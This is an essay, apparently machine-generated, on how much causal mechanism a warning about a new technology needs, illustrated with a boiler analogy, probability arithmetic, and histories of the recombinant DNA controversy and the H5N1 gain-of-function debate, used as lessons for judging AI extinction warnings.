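# How specific must a warning about a new technology be? Lessons from recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research, ozone and climate for judging AI threat models

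## What a warning claims, and what a mechanism adds to it

A warning about a technology is a claim, made in time for others to act, that it will or may cause harm. Many warnings come before the technology has hurt anybody, and some come before anyone has built it. In the 1970s scientists warned about moving genes between organisms, about the exhaust of supersonic aircraft and about the gases in spray cans. Today some researchers warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone. Critics of such warnings often ask for a mechanism, the chain of causal steps by which the technology would produce the harm. Most of the older warnings have had time to turn out right or wrong, so we can compare how much of the mechanism people had worked out with what happened later.

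Suppose a landlord puts a gas boiler in a bedroom cupboard. One neighbour objects that it is powerful and new and that nobody should sleep near it. Another points out that pigeons nest on the ledge by the flue. A nest would block the flue and send the exhaust back into the room. The burner would then run short of fresh air and make carbon monoxide, which replaces oxygen in the blood and can kill a sleeper. Both neighbours may be right to worry, but only the second has said anything that someone could check by inspecting the flue.

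Most real warnings fall somewhere between the two. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". As quoted in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Philip Ball, 2026), his posts give a cause (AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people), a harm and a date, but they do not describe how the cause would lead to the harm.

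### The parts of a warning

A warning can be split into six parts: the source of the danger, the path from source to harm, the harm itself, its size, its timing and the remedy. A warning can be precise about one of these and vague about another. Coxon's warning is precise about size, since it covers everyone, and fairly precise about timing.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes a complaint of this kind using a standard formula, R = H × E × V. Risk is the probability of a hazard, times the value of whatever is exposed to it, times the vulnerability of what is exposed. In warnings of extinction, the exposure is enormous and easy to state: every human life from some date in the next decade onwards. The hazard is just "AI", which Benthall considers far too loose a term for so large a claim. Benthall also asks which outcomes are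 supposed to be as bad as extinction, so the harm is a little unclear too. The formula has no term for the path to harm, but H and V both depend on it. When there is no record of past cases, estimating how often a hazard will arise, or what it will do to the people exposed to it, requires some idea of the steps involved.

A date is the part of a warning most easily mistaken for rigour. The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026) points out in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that a date is an additional claim. Someone who predicts dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 needs a separate argument for each further claim: that companies will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards and that they will then wipe out humanity, all by that year. Adding the year makes the warning harder to defend without making it any clearer how the harm would happen.

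People who write emergency alerts also have a list of parts. PreventionWeb's *key elements of effective warnings* has five: the source (here, whoever issues the alert), the hazard and its impacts, the location, guidance on what to do, and the time. *Content Mapping*, by Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, reports that messages with all five help people decide how to protect themselves, and that a large majority of the alerts sent to American mobile phones lack at least one. The list doesn't include the path. Someone who gets a flood alert doesn't need the hydrology explained, because floods are familiar and forecasters have a record. With a new technology, the hazard is usually unfamiliar and forecasters have no record, so people argue about the path.

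### A scale for mechanism, and a set of verdicts

Mechanistic specificity is how much of the causal chain a warning states, supports and quantifies. The scale below, from 0 to 4, is a working tool for comparing the historical cases and is not established in the scientific literature.

| Level | What the warning contains | The boiler |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alarm at novelty or power alone | "It's powerful and new, and I don't like it." |
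| 1 | A named hazard and harm | "It could poison somebody with carbon monoxide." |
| 2 | A possible causal path | "A nest could block the flue and send the exhaust back into the bedroom." |
| 3 | A path whose links each have independent support | "There is a nest in the flue, smoke from a match drifts back into the room, and a meter by the burner shows carbon monoxide." |
| 4 | A quantified model that predicts observations | "The burner gives off 0.03 cubic metres of carbon monoxide an hour and the sealed room holds 30, so the meter should read 500 parts per million after half an hour and 1,000 after an hour." It does. |

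The levels are cumulative, so a chain with four well-supported links and one guess is still at Level 2, though it matters a great deal which link is the guess. The scale grades only the warning, so the boiler may be lethal even if the neighbour's warning is at Level 0.

Researchers who model the risks of AI have arrived at similar divisions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, recommends mapping the causal pathways from hazard to harm and then estimating how likely and how severe each one is. Doing both would move a warning from Level 2 towards Level 4, which is roughly what critics who want a formal model of AI risk are asking for. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws flowcharts of the steps from a risk's source to concrete harms, and deliberately does not try to model the risk in numbers. Such a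 flowchart stays at Level 2 until someone finds evidence for the causal links it shows.

A warning's level is separate from its outcome, for which there are five possible verdicts. A warning is vindicated if people later observed the harm, or clear evidence that it was on its way. The verdict is "right harm, wrong path" if the harm came, but by steps, or at a place, time or size, that the warning did not give, as when carbon monoxide kills the tenant but comes from a charcoal grill. A warning counts as averted if people took precautions, so that the absence of harm does not by itself show the warning was false. It is unfounded if investigation shows that the harm could not come about as feared, for instance because the boiler is electric. A warning that fits none of these verdicts is open.

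"Averted" is the verdict most open to abuse, since anyone whose prediction failed can say that the precautions worked. But it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that there was never any danger. In *The Environment and Disease*, the British medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965) describes a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, sixteen of them died of lung cancer, compared with one expected from national death rates. Eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with an expected fraction of a death. The refinery had made changes in 1923, long before anybody recognised a hazard, and the men who started work after that year had no nasal cancers and no excess of lung cancer. An observer who watched only these later recruits would have concluded that refining nickel had always been safe, when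 in fact the changes had removed the hazard.

### Possible mechanisms and actual ones

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 corresponds to a distinction philosophers of science draw between explanations of how something could work and explanations of how it actually works. Carl Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* sets out this distinction for neuroscience. A how-possibly model is a loosely constrained conjecture about parts and activities that would produce the phenomenon if they existed, and its author may have no idea whether they do. A how-actually model describes the real parts, what they do and how they fit together. In between are how-plausibly models, which are more or less consistent with what people know about the parts.

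Craver's main example is a set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse in the squid's giant nerve fibre. The equations fitted very well, and other researchers could use them to derive the behaviour of many other kinds of neuron. But Hodgkin and Huxley insisted they had not explained the pulse. Their equations relied on "activation particles" in the cell membrane, which were a convenient fiction. The explanation came when researchers found the channels through which charged atoms cross the membrane. They purified and sequenced the channels, recorded from single ones and changed the pulse by tampering with them. Craver counts a part as real when several independent methods detect it and researchers can use it to change something else. The example is also a caution about Level 4, because good numbers do not make up for missing links in a mechanism.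 Ptolemy could predict where the planets would appear without knowing what moved them.

A gap in a mechanism does little damage if everyone can see it. Craver is more worried about what he calls filler terms, words such as "activate", "encode" or "produce" that replace a missing step and give an illusion of understanding. Warnings about technology also use filler terms. "Escapes", "spreads" and "takes over" may each be shorthand for a process that somebody could spell out, or may hide the fact that nobody knows how the process would work.

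The distinction carries over only partly, because Craver is writing about explaining things that already happen. A harm that has never occurred cannot have a how-actually explanation from end to end. The most anyone can offer in advance is a how-plausibly chain in which people have seen each link work separately, which is what Level 3 requires.

Plausibility, for its part, shifts as knowledge grows. Hill's paper lists nine things to consider before concluding that an association between, say, a dust and a disease is a case of cause and effect. Biological plausibility is the sixth, and Hill is convinced that one cannot demand it, because what is plausible "depends upon the biological knowledge of the day". A nineteenth-century prize essayist, writing on the fallacies of statistics, gave as an example of an absurd inference a ship's passenger who caught typhus and blamed the vermin on the bodies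 of the sick. Body lice do carry typhus. (Hill's list also includes "specificity", in another sense: whether the association is confined to particular workers and particular diseases.)

Later epidemiologists have taken the point further. In *Turtles all the way down*, Buis and van Roosmalen (2021) observe that many researchers write at length about a possible biological mechanism behind their findings because they assume that having one somehow bears on the quality of the work. Every mechanism rests on a finer one, so a determined critic can always ask for the next.

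Hill thought the figures for nickel refiners proved a grave industrial hazard, even though no one had identified the substance that was causing the cancers. Sixteen deaths where one was expected is strong evidence with or without a mechanism. But Hill's case doesn't show that a warning about a new technology can do without one, because someone who warns of a harm before it happens has no deaths to count and has to rely on analogy, theory and experiments on the separate links in the causal chain. The earlier the warning, the more it depends on the mechanism.

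### What a mechanism is good for

The most obvious use of a mechanism is to raise or lower credence, the degree of belief that a warning deserves. *Epidemiology and biological plausibility in assessing causality* points out that knowledge of a mechanism comes from outside the epidemiological studies. This knowledge does not help much in judging whether a study was sound, but it is evidence about whether one thing causes another. A mechanism can also count against a warning. If the flue has a wire cage over it, pigeons cannot nest there, and one step in the second neighbour's story fails. Credence in poisoning by that route should then fall a long way, and credence in poisoning by any route at all should fall less.

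A mechanism also limits the scope of the worry. Craver describes experiments in which the psychologist Daniel Povinelli gave chimpanzees a stick and a clear tube with a peanut inside and a small trap in the floor. Only three of seven learned to push the peanut from the side that kept it out of the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, those three still avoided it. They seem to have learned a rule without understanding why it worked. Similarly, people who know only that "boilers are dangerous" will fear an electric boiler and may see nothing wrong with using a charcoal grill indoors.

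A mechanism can also help in finding a remedy, because each link in the causal chain is a place to break it. Engineers have systematic ways of looking for the best place, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends two of them for AI. Fault trees start from the harm and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while event trees start from a first failure and work forwards. But a remedy may not require knowing the full chain. "The whole chain may have to be unravelled or a few links may suffice," Hill writes. In the London cholera epidemic of 1854, John Snow counted 71 deaths per 10,000 houses among customers of a company that supplied sewage-polluted water, and 5 per 10,000 among those of a rival with clean water. Snow had found only one link, the water, but people could act on it thirty years before Robert Koch's work on the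 cholera bacterium.

Finally, a mechanism gives us something to test. If one thing acts on another, changing the first should change the second. A mechanism should also leave traces unrelated to the outcome we care about. In the standard account of the nerve channels, a charged part of the channel rotates as it opens, which should produce a tiny extra current. Researchers have found a current of the right size, and it seems to play no part in the nerve's signalling. Similarly, a boiler that is short of air burns with a yellow flame and leaves soot. Such traces matter more for warnings than for most science, because testing a warning directly means letting the harm happen.

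### The arithmetic of detail

Detail makes a warning easier to check but makes the exact story less likely to come true. If a warning describes five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). Adding a sixth step can only lower that figure or leave it unchanged. Yet people often judge the more detailed story more probable, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. They may find "a nest blocks the flue and the tenant dies of carbon monoxide" more probable than "the tenant dies of carbon monoxide", although the second includes the first and every other way that could happen.

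Now take a harm that could come about by ten independent paths, each with a 3% chance. The chance that none of them occurs is 0.97 multiplied by itself ten times, about 74%, which leaves about a 26% chance that at least one does. A critic could go through the ten stories one by one, correctly call each of them very unlikely, and still be wrong to call the harm very unlikely. (Whether 26% is enough to act on depends on what the precaution would cost and how much there is to lose.)

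Both calculations are easy to misuse. In *the multiple stage fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to people who break an event into many stages, give each a middling probability and multiply these to get a result close to zero. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had cleared four of the six, the same method implied 25%, while prediction markets stood at 74%. Yudkowsky thinks people fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages succeeded, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and avoid probabilities like 90%. The last error can matter a lot, since raising each of the five steps above from 80% to 90% raises the probability of the whole path from 33% to 59%.

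Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the odds of reviving frozen bodies Yudkowsky had also attacked, replied that those figures were conditional on the earlier stages and that one route really was far more likely than the others. He also wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. His reply seems fair, since one surprising primary season doesn't discredit multiplying probabilities, and Yudkowsky allows that a low starting probability for Trump may have been reasonable.

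The post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse error, in which someone lists many paths to a harm and slightly overestimates each, making the harm look almost certain. If each of the ten paths above has a 1% chance rather than 3%, the total is about 10% rather than 26%. Few people can tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance for something that has never happened. The post adds that hardly anyone does this sum openly, and that people instead say "the case is disjunctive", which hides the overestimate.

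The 26% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the paths are independent. The chance of harm would be 3% if the ten paths only ever occurred together, and 30% if no two could occur together. In a more realistic case, all ten need some earlier event that has a 10% chance of happening, and once it has happened, each path has a 30% chance, independently of the others. Each path still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance that at least one occurs is just under 10%. Davila Montenegro raises the same problem for AI forecasts, cautioning that their uncertainties may be linked, so multiplying guesses can mislead.

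No list of paths is complete, either. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* acknowledges that it is very difficult to foresee every sequence of events that could lead to harm from a technology as complex as AI, and any path nobody has thought of adds to the total. Refuting one of ten independent paths lowers the total only from 26% to 24%, but if all ten depend on the same condition, refuting that condition brings the total to zero. A critic can therefore achieve more by looking for a shared condition before disputing the most vivid scenario.

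## Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1982: a possible path that experiments did not bear out

Recombinant DNA is DNA assembled from the DNA of different organisms. The method that made it common uses enzymes that cut DNA wherever a certain short sequence occurs. Some of these enzymes leave sticky ends, which let any two pieces cut by the same enzyme join, whether they come from a toad or a bacterium. A researcher can splice a toad gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries apart from its chromosome, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. Whenever the bacterium divides, it copies the toad gene along with its own genes. A flask of these bacteria yields many copies of the gene and sometimes the protein it codes for, which is how drug companies came to make human insulin in bacteria. Nearly all the early work used Escherichia coli (E. coli), a species that also lives in the human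 gut.

### Pollack's telephone call

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to use SV40, a virus isolated from monkeys in 1960, to carry a foreign gene into animal cells. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some batches of polio vaccine, which manufacturers grew in monkey kidney cells. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that Berg also planned to join SV40 DNA to that of a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) and put the hybrid into E. coli. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says Berg never meant to put the hybrid into bacteria, but according to Fredrickson, Berg later told his co-workers to postpone that step.

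That June Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island. One of the teachers, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, was appalled and telephoned Berg. SV40 makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and E. coli lives in people, so Pollack worried that the altered bacterium might carry the tumour virus's genes into somebody's gut. Most of the steps are missing from this warning, so it only just reaches Level 2, a possible causal path.

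Berg was indignant, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), but he asked other scientists what they thought and shelved the bacterial step that autumn. The rest of the work went ahead, and Jackson, Symons and Berg reported splicing phage genes and a group of E. coli genes into SV40 in *Biochemical Method for Inserting New Genetic Information into DNA* (1972).

Berg also organised a meeting in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, where about a hundred scientists reviewed what was known about viruses and human cancer. They could not find one case in which a known virus had caused a human cancer. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available information did not suggest any change in their cancer rates, though closer study was clearly needed. This was already some evidence against the last step in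 Pollack's path, because SV40 itself ought to be more dangerous than a few of its genes inside a bacterium.

### From one experiment to a moratorium

Berg's way of joining DNA was so laborious that few laboratories could have copied it. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, described a much easier method at a conference on nucleic acids in New Hampshire. He and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used a single enzyme to join two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. Somebody at the talk called out that scientists could now combine any DNA.

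Before going home, the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, warned in the letter that researchers might create hybrid plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature", and that some of these might be hazardous to laboratory workers and the public. The letter identifies a hazard but barely specifies what harm it might cause, so it is at Level 1 at best. Edward Ziff, one of the two researchers who had pressed for the discussion, was more specific that autumn. He feared that a harmless bacterium that lives in people might become able to cause cancer, but stressed that the risk was still hypothetical (The Spectator, 1973).

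The Academy asked Berg to form a committee. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. Type 1 was making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. Type 2 was joining the DNA of tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The committee also asked researchers to think carefully before cloning any animal DNA. The eleven signatories included Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA.

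Their warning was clearly at Level 2, and they explained the path in only a few sentences. Researchers need a bacterium such as E. coli to multiply the DNA. Strains of E. coli commonly live in the human intestine, where they can swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. New DNA might therefore spread widely among people, animals, plants or bacteria, "with unpredictable effects". For tumour viruses, they named a possible effect, a rise in cancer.

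It helps to write out the steps that the cancer story needs:

1. The altered bacterium gets from a laboratory bench into a person.
2. It survives in the gut among the bacteria already there, or passes its new DNA to one that will.
3. The viral DNA gets out of the bacterium and into the person's own cells.
4. It turns some of those cells into a tumour.
5. For an epidemic, the bacterium or the DNA then spreads to other people.

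Nobody doubted that the first step could happen, since biochemists then sucked up cultures by mouth through a pipette plugged with cotton wool. Berg and colleagues wrote only two things about survival and transfer, that E. coli strains live in the gut and that they can exchange genes. They gave no rate for either, did not estimate how much viral DNA a person would have to take in, and did not explain how DNA inside a bacterium would reach a human cell. They acknowledged that their concern was a judgment of "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to oversee experiments to evaluate the hazards.

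The letter was precise about the remedy. Any biologist could tell from it which experiments to stop, and as far as anyone knows, all of them stopped, including those who thought the whole thing was silly.

### Four days at Asilomar

The moratorium was meant to last until an international conference could look at the hazards properly. About 150 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, with 16 journalists and a few lawyers.

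Letters written before the meeting contained some elaborate scenarios. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study for an institute concerned with the risks of AI, describes one from the bacteriologist Roy Curtiss. Another scientist wanted to add genes for digesting cellulose to E. coli, so that people could live on plants they cannot now digest. Curtiss pointed out that cellulose is roughage, and that if gut bacteria digested it, people might get more bowel disease, including cancer.

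At the conference, a working group on the DNA of animals and other complex organisms set out three general ways a cloned gene could do harm. It could produce a poison in the bacterium that carried it, make that bacterium more virulent or able to live somewhere new, or enter the cells of a plant or animal and alter them. This was more systematic than the 1974 letter but still at Level 2, because nobody had evidence for the separate links. The group then sorted experiments into classes of hazard and attached containment rules to each. Fredrickson, who was director of the NIH when it issued its own rules the following year, calls the way the group did this arbitrary. "Shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher clones fragments of an animal's entire DNA without knowing what is in them, went into the highest hazard class.

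The South African biologist Sydney Brenner advocated a different approach, biological containment. Researchers would use bacteria and phages too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so an escape would not matter much. This approach targets survival because every epidemic scenario depends on it, whatever gene the bacterium carries.

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, announced at the start that the conference would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of human beings. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, explain that there was too little time and that applications to plants, animals and people were speculative and a long way off. Berg told Grace that the participants also felt they had no control over germ warfare. One working group nevertheless wrote that military use was perhaps the greatest potential hazard and called for a treaty to ban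 it. The agenda therefore covered accidents but not deliberate misuse, and the debate about deliberately engineered pathogens came later.

On the last morning the organisers presented a statement they had written overnight. It ended the moratorium, matched containment levels to supposed risk, and kept a short list of experiments that nobody should do yet. Only four or five people voted against it.

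### The reasons for thinking nothing would happen

Bernard Davis, a bacterial physiologist at Harvard, had sent Berg a counter-argument in September 1974. According to Grace's summary of the historian Sheldon Krimsky's reconstruction, Davis argued that bacteria pick up foreign DNA all the time, including in the human gut, so nature is always making recombinants. Whether a new one spreads depends on whether it competes better than the organisms around it. If the planned recombinants had that kind of advantage, they would already be widespread. Since they were not, Davis concluded that they had no advantage and would die out. The only people at risk, in his view, were laboratory workers, who might catch an infection.

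If Davis was right, it made no difference whether the gene came from a tumour virus, coded for a toxin or allowed the new organism to digest cellulose, because every epidemic scenario required the organism to spread.

The argument had two weak points. First, nobody in 1974 had shown that bacteria in nature take up the DNA of distant species, and if they don't, the combinations in question might never have occurred naturally. Second, whether a gene helps a bacterium depends on its surroundings. Resistance to an antibiotic may be a burden in one person's gut and a great help in the gut of somebody taking the antibiotic. The argument is therefore stronger against concerns about tumour genes than against concerns about the Type 1 drug-resistance experiments.

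Renato Dulbecco, a virologist whose laboratory had taught Berg to work with animal viruses, examined each step in the proposed route to cancer. He argued that a tumour gene carried by a plasmid or phage would be about as infectious as ordinary SV40. He expected the laboratory strain of E. coli to disappear from the intestine because it had no advantage there, and bacteria carrying an extra plasmid to disappear sooner. If a gut cell did pick up the DNA, he argued, it would not become a source of further infection. He concluded that recombinant viruses needed no more care than the tumour viruses people already handled.

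Most laboratories used K-12, a strain of E. coli taken from a patient at Stanford's hospital in the 1920s and kept in culture ever since. At Asilomar, two British bacteriologists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experiments indicating that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The working group on plasmids had also considered how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but according to Fredrickson, its report was too long for the participants to take in. When Anderson asked which members of the group had ever handled bacteria capable of causing an epidemic, they admitted that they had too little experience.

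The best-known opponents of the Asilomar statement may have had a point, but their objections did not bear on whether a gut bacterium could give anyone cancer. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but by then wanted the moratorium lifted without the restrictions that the plasmid group proposed. In the annual report of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1976), which he directed, he asked how anyone could make logical rules for dangers that nobody could measure, when there was no effective way to regulate work even with known pathogens. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate who had discovered that bacteria mate, feared that recommendations would become law. Cohen refused to endorse a statement without seeing its final wording, and complained afterwards that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so.

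### Filling in the blanks

The NIH turned the Asilomar statement into guidelines in June and July 1976. They specified four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out (P4). There were also three levels of biological containment, the lowest of which, EK1, allowed standard K-12. EK2 required a strain so disabled that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required researchers to check the strain's safety by feeding it to animals. The guidelines included a survival rate, one of the figures missing in 1974, but as a requirement for strains to meet and not yet as an experimental finding.

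In 1977 the NIH sponsored a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, on the risks of experiments with K-12. It focused on infectious disease, a subject on which Asilomar had had too few specialists. The participants considered whether a piece of foreign DNA could turn K-12 into a dangerous gut pathogen, and concluded that this was not a serious hazard. A bacterium needs many abilities at once to make people ill and spread between them, and K-12 lacks several, including the ability to settle in a normal intestine. By the end of that year, specialists in infectious disease agreed almost unanimously. The conclusion rested largely on what bacteriologists already knew, and Fredrickson notes that the plasmid group had made similar deductions in time for Asilomar.

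The Falmouth meeting addressed whether K-12 itself could cause disease, but left open whether it might deliver a tumour virus, which was Pollack's original worry. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH tested this with polyoma, a virus that infects mice and causes tumours in rodents, so mice could stand in for the people in Pollack's scenario.

Researchers first had to establish how infectious the viral DNA is without the virus's protein coat. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. Even so, a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of a microgram was typically enough to cause an infection. Animals that ate micrograms of the DNA did not become infected, although each microgram was 1,000 to 10,000 times the dose that would have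 infected them by injection. Loose viral DNA evidently has great difficulty getting from the gut into the rest of the body.

In the main experiment, researchers put the complete polyoma genome into K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice, some by mouth and some by injection. The mice did not become infected. Infection should have been easier than in Pollack's scenario, because the bacteria carried all the virus's genes and the injected bacteria did not have to make the difficult passage out of the gut.

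The experiments did not reassure everyone. Some preparations of the recombinant DNA did infect mice when the researchers injected the DNA without the bacteria, and a few biologists took this to mean that cloning had opened a new route for viral DNA. Disabled strains of E. coli also survived better in volunteers who swallowed them than the strains' designers had predicted. At the end of 1979, nobody had yet tested whether such strains pass genes to the anaerobic bacteria that make up most of the gut's population. The mouse experiments covered only one virus, one strain and one host species, so they could not answer every question that Berg and colleagues had raised in 1974.

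Ordinary research was meanwhile providing a much larger test. In February 1978 Berg drafted, but never published, a revision of the 1974 letter. By then more than 250 studies had involved recombinant DNA, with "no indication of harm to humans or the environment", and Berg wrote that the experience had "strikingly altered our assessment". When researchers made altered bacteria compete with their unaltered relatives, the altered ones lost, as Davis had predicted, unless the conditions favoured them. Antibiotics create conditions of that kind.

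The NIH relaxed its rules as evidence accumulated that the risks were lower than feared, and occasionally before that evidence was published. It first relaxed them substantially at the end of 1978, some months before the polyoma results were in print. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reports that the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reached a similar view in 1981. The office found that the early fears of accidentally releasing dangerous new microbes were on the whole ill-founded, though it would not call the techniques "totally without risk". By July 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), many people thought the first estimates of risk had been exaggerated, and six years of successive changes to the guidelines reflected this.

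### Wrong, but was it unreasonable?

Berg and Singer, who had helped raise the alarm, wrote in 1995 that the "overwhelming assessment" was now that the scientists who had seen no risk at all in the 1970s had been right. Researchers had done millions of experiments, and nobody had documented any hazard to public health. Researchers had also learned that DNA moves between species in nature, the premise Davis had lacked in 1974.

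There is little reason to credit the airlocks and disabled bacteria for the safety record, because most of those millions of experiments took place after the NIH had relaxed the rules, some of them in high schools. The disabled bacteria were also hardier than people believed. The geneticist George Church told Grace that he and his colleagues had gone back to these strains and found that they could live on the contents of burst wild E. coli, which are plentiful in sewers. If escape and survival had been enough to cause an epidemic, there were many chances for one. So the warning about accidents with ordinary cloning in E. coli K-12 should be judged unfounded, not averted. The evidence is thinner for "any DNA" in any organism, which is roughly what Singer and Söll were worried about. The conference never issued a warning about deliberate misuse that anyone could grade, though Grace cites reports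 that the Soviet Union did use recombinant techniques to engineer weapons.

Grace judged the dangers of accidents to have been "close to non-existent" but found that scientists still disagree about how reasonable the concern was in 1974. Many of Berg's colleagues think the scientists should have known better. Berg, looking back, thought they had overestimated the risks but had no data to go on. He also recalled that the committee's members believed the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but that none of them could say the risk was zero. Being unable to rule out a risk is a coherent reason for a short pause, and people who held that view did not make a false prediction.

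Grace knows of no strong argument for safety that people at the time should have seen. This seems a little generous to them, since Davis and Dulbecco had made arguments before the conference that turned out to be largely correct. But those arguments lacked independent support for their links. In 1974 the warning and the case against it were both at Level 2, and anyone choosing between them had to rely on a hunch about bacterial ecology, a subject most molecular biologists had never studied. By late 1979, one signatory of the 1974 letter thought the committee would have raised the issue differently if it had known that researchers would settle on K-12 and on plasmids that cannot transfer themselves. The committee had been imagining many strains, some of them well adapted to the gut.

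Opinions of the moratorium were not much closer by 2025, the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting. Watson had dismissed it in the 1970s as "a silly emotional response". Baltimore told Distillations that "things would have been a lot worse" without it. He had told Grace ten years earlier that the technology was not very risky, so he was presumably thinking of politics and public trust rather than an epidemic. The historian Luis Campos, who was organising an anniversary meeting at Asilomar, credited the 1975 participants with making room for disagreement when they had no evidence, and compared their position with that of people now arguing about AI.

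The vagueness did cause problems. The Asilomar working groups had no way to rank the hazards, so they restricted whole categories of harmless research to scarce high-containment laboratories. Watson remembered waiting a couple of years to do the experiments he wanted. People outside the profession had to guess what the hazards were. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, publicly wondered whether Harvard would produce an incurable disease or a monster. Time's *Doomsday* quoted Robert Sinsheimer, the chairman of biology at Caltech, on the "great and terrible power" that biologists now held, which on its own is a Level 0 warning. Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978, none of which passed. Berg, who had helped start the fear, spent much of those years trying to calm it.

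Still, the moratorium lasted about seven months, and the committee had limited it to two types of work and asked for experiments in the same letter. Level 3 evidence would have required the results of the polyoma experiments, which nobody could have had in July 1974. Watson's complaint that one cannot write logical rules for unmeasured dangers was partly fair, but the NIH's approach of starting with strict rules and loosening them as measurements came in worked tolerably well. Some of those measurements could have come sooner. More bacteriologists at Asilomar, and more time for the evidence on K-12, might have saved a year or two.

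The moratorium was useful partly because it ended. Rowe and Martin had to splice a tumour virus into a plasmid and grow it in E. coli to find out whether doing so was dangerous. This was a Type 2 experiment, one of those the committee had asked everyone to put off. If the moratorium had continued until somebody proved such work safe, nobody could have done the experiment that supplied the best evidence, and Pollack's worry might still be unresolved.

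## Gain-of-function research, 2011 to 2026: an agreed path and no agreed numbers

The scientists who signed the 1974 letter worried that a harmless bacterium might become dangerous by accident. In 2011 the public learned that two teams of virologists had deliberately made a dangerous bird flu virus better at spreading between mammals. This time hardly anybody disputed how the harm would come about, but people disagreed about how likely it was, and the two best-known estimates differed by a factor of tens of millions.

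Policymakers use "gain-of-function research" to mean altering a germ so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new kinds of host. Researchers do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines and other defences, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* explains. Biologists also use the phrase more loosely for any change that gives an organism a new ability, such as engineering bacteria to make human insulin.

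Regulators worry about a much narrower class. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) defines it as new microbes that are likely to be virulent in people and to spread efficiently between them. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) adds that the microbe is not currently present in the human population, so few people would be immune.

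### From ferrets to a funding pause

In the early 2000s, the H5N1 bird flu virus killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so more easily. At a conference in Malta in 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced that his team had produced an H5N1 virus that spread between ferrets, which virologists generally regard as the best animal model of human influenza (Doherty and Thomas, 2012, *Dangerous for ferrets*). Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo, had a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and a human strain. The NIH had funded both studies.

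When the teams tried to publish, a committee that advises the NIH on biosecurity asked them to wait. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the committee feared that the details would help somebody build a weapon. In early 2012 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such work, but the pause lasted more than eight months. Meanwhile, the committee withdrew its objection, and both papers came out in full. Michael Imperiale, a committee member, complained that Fouchier's original manuscript had not made clear that the altered virus spread less readily than seasonal flu and that ferrets infected through the air did not die.

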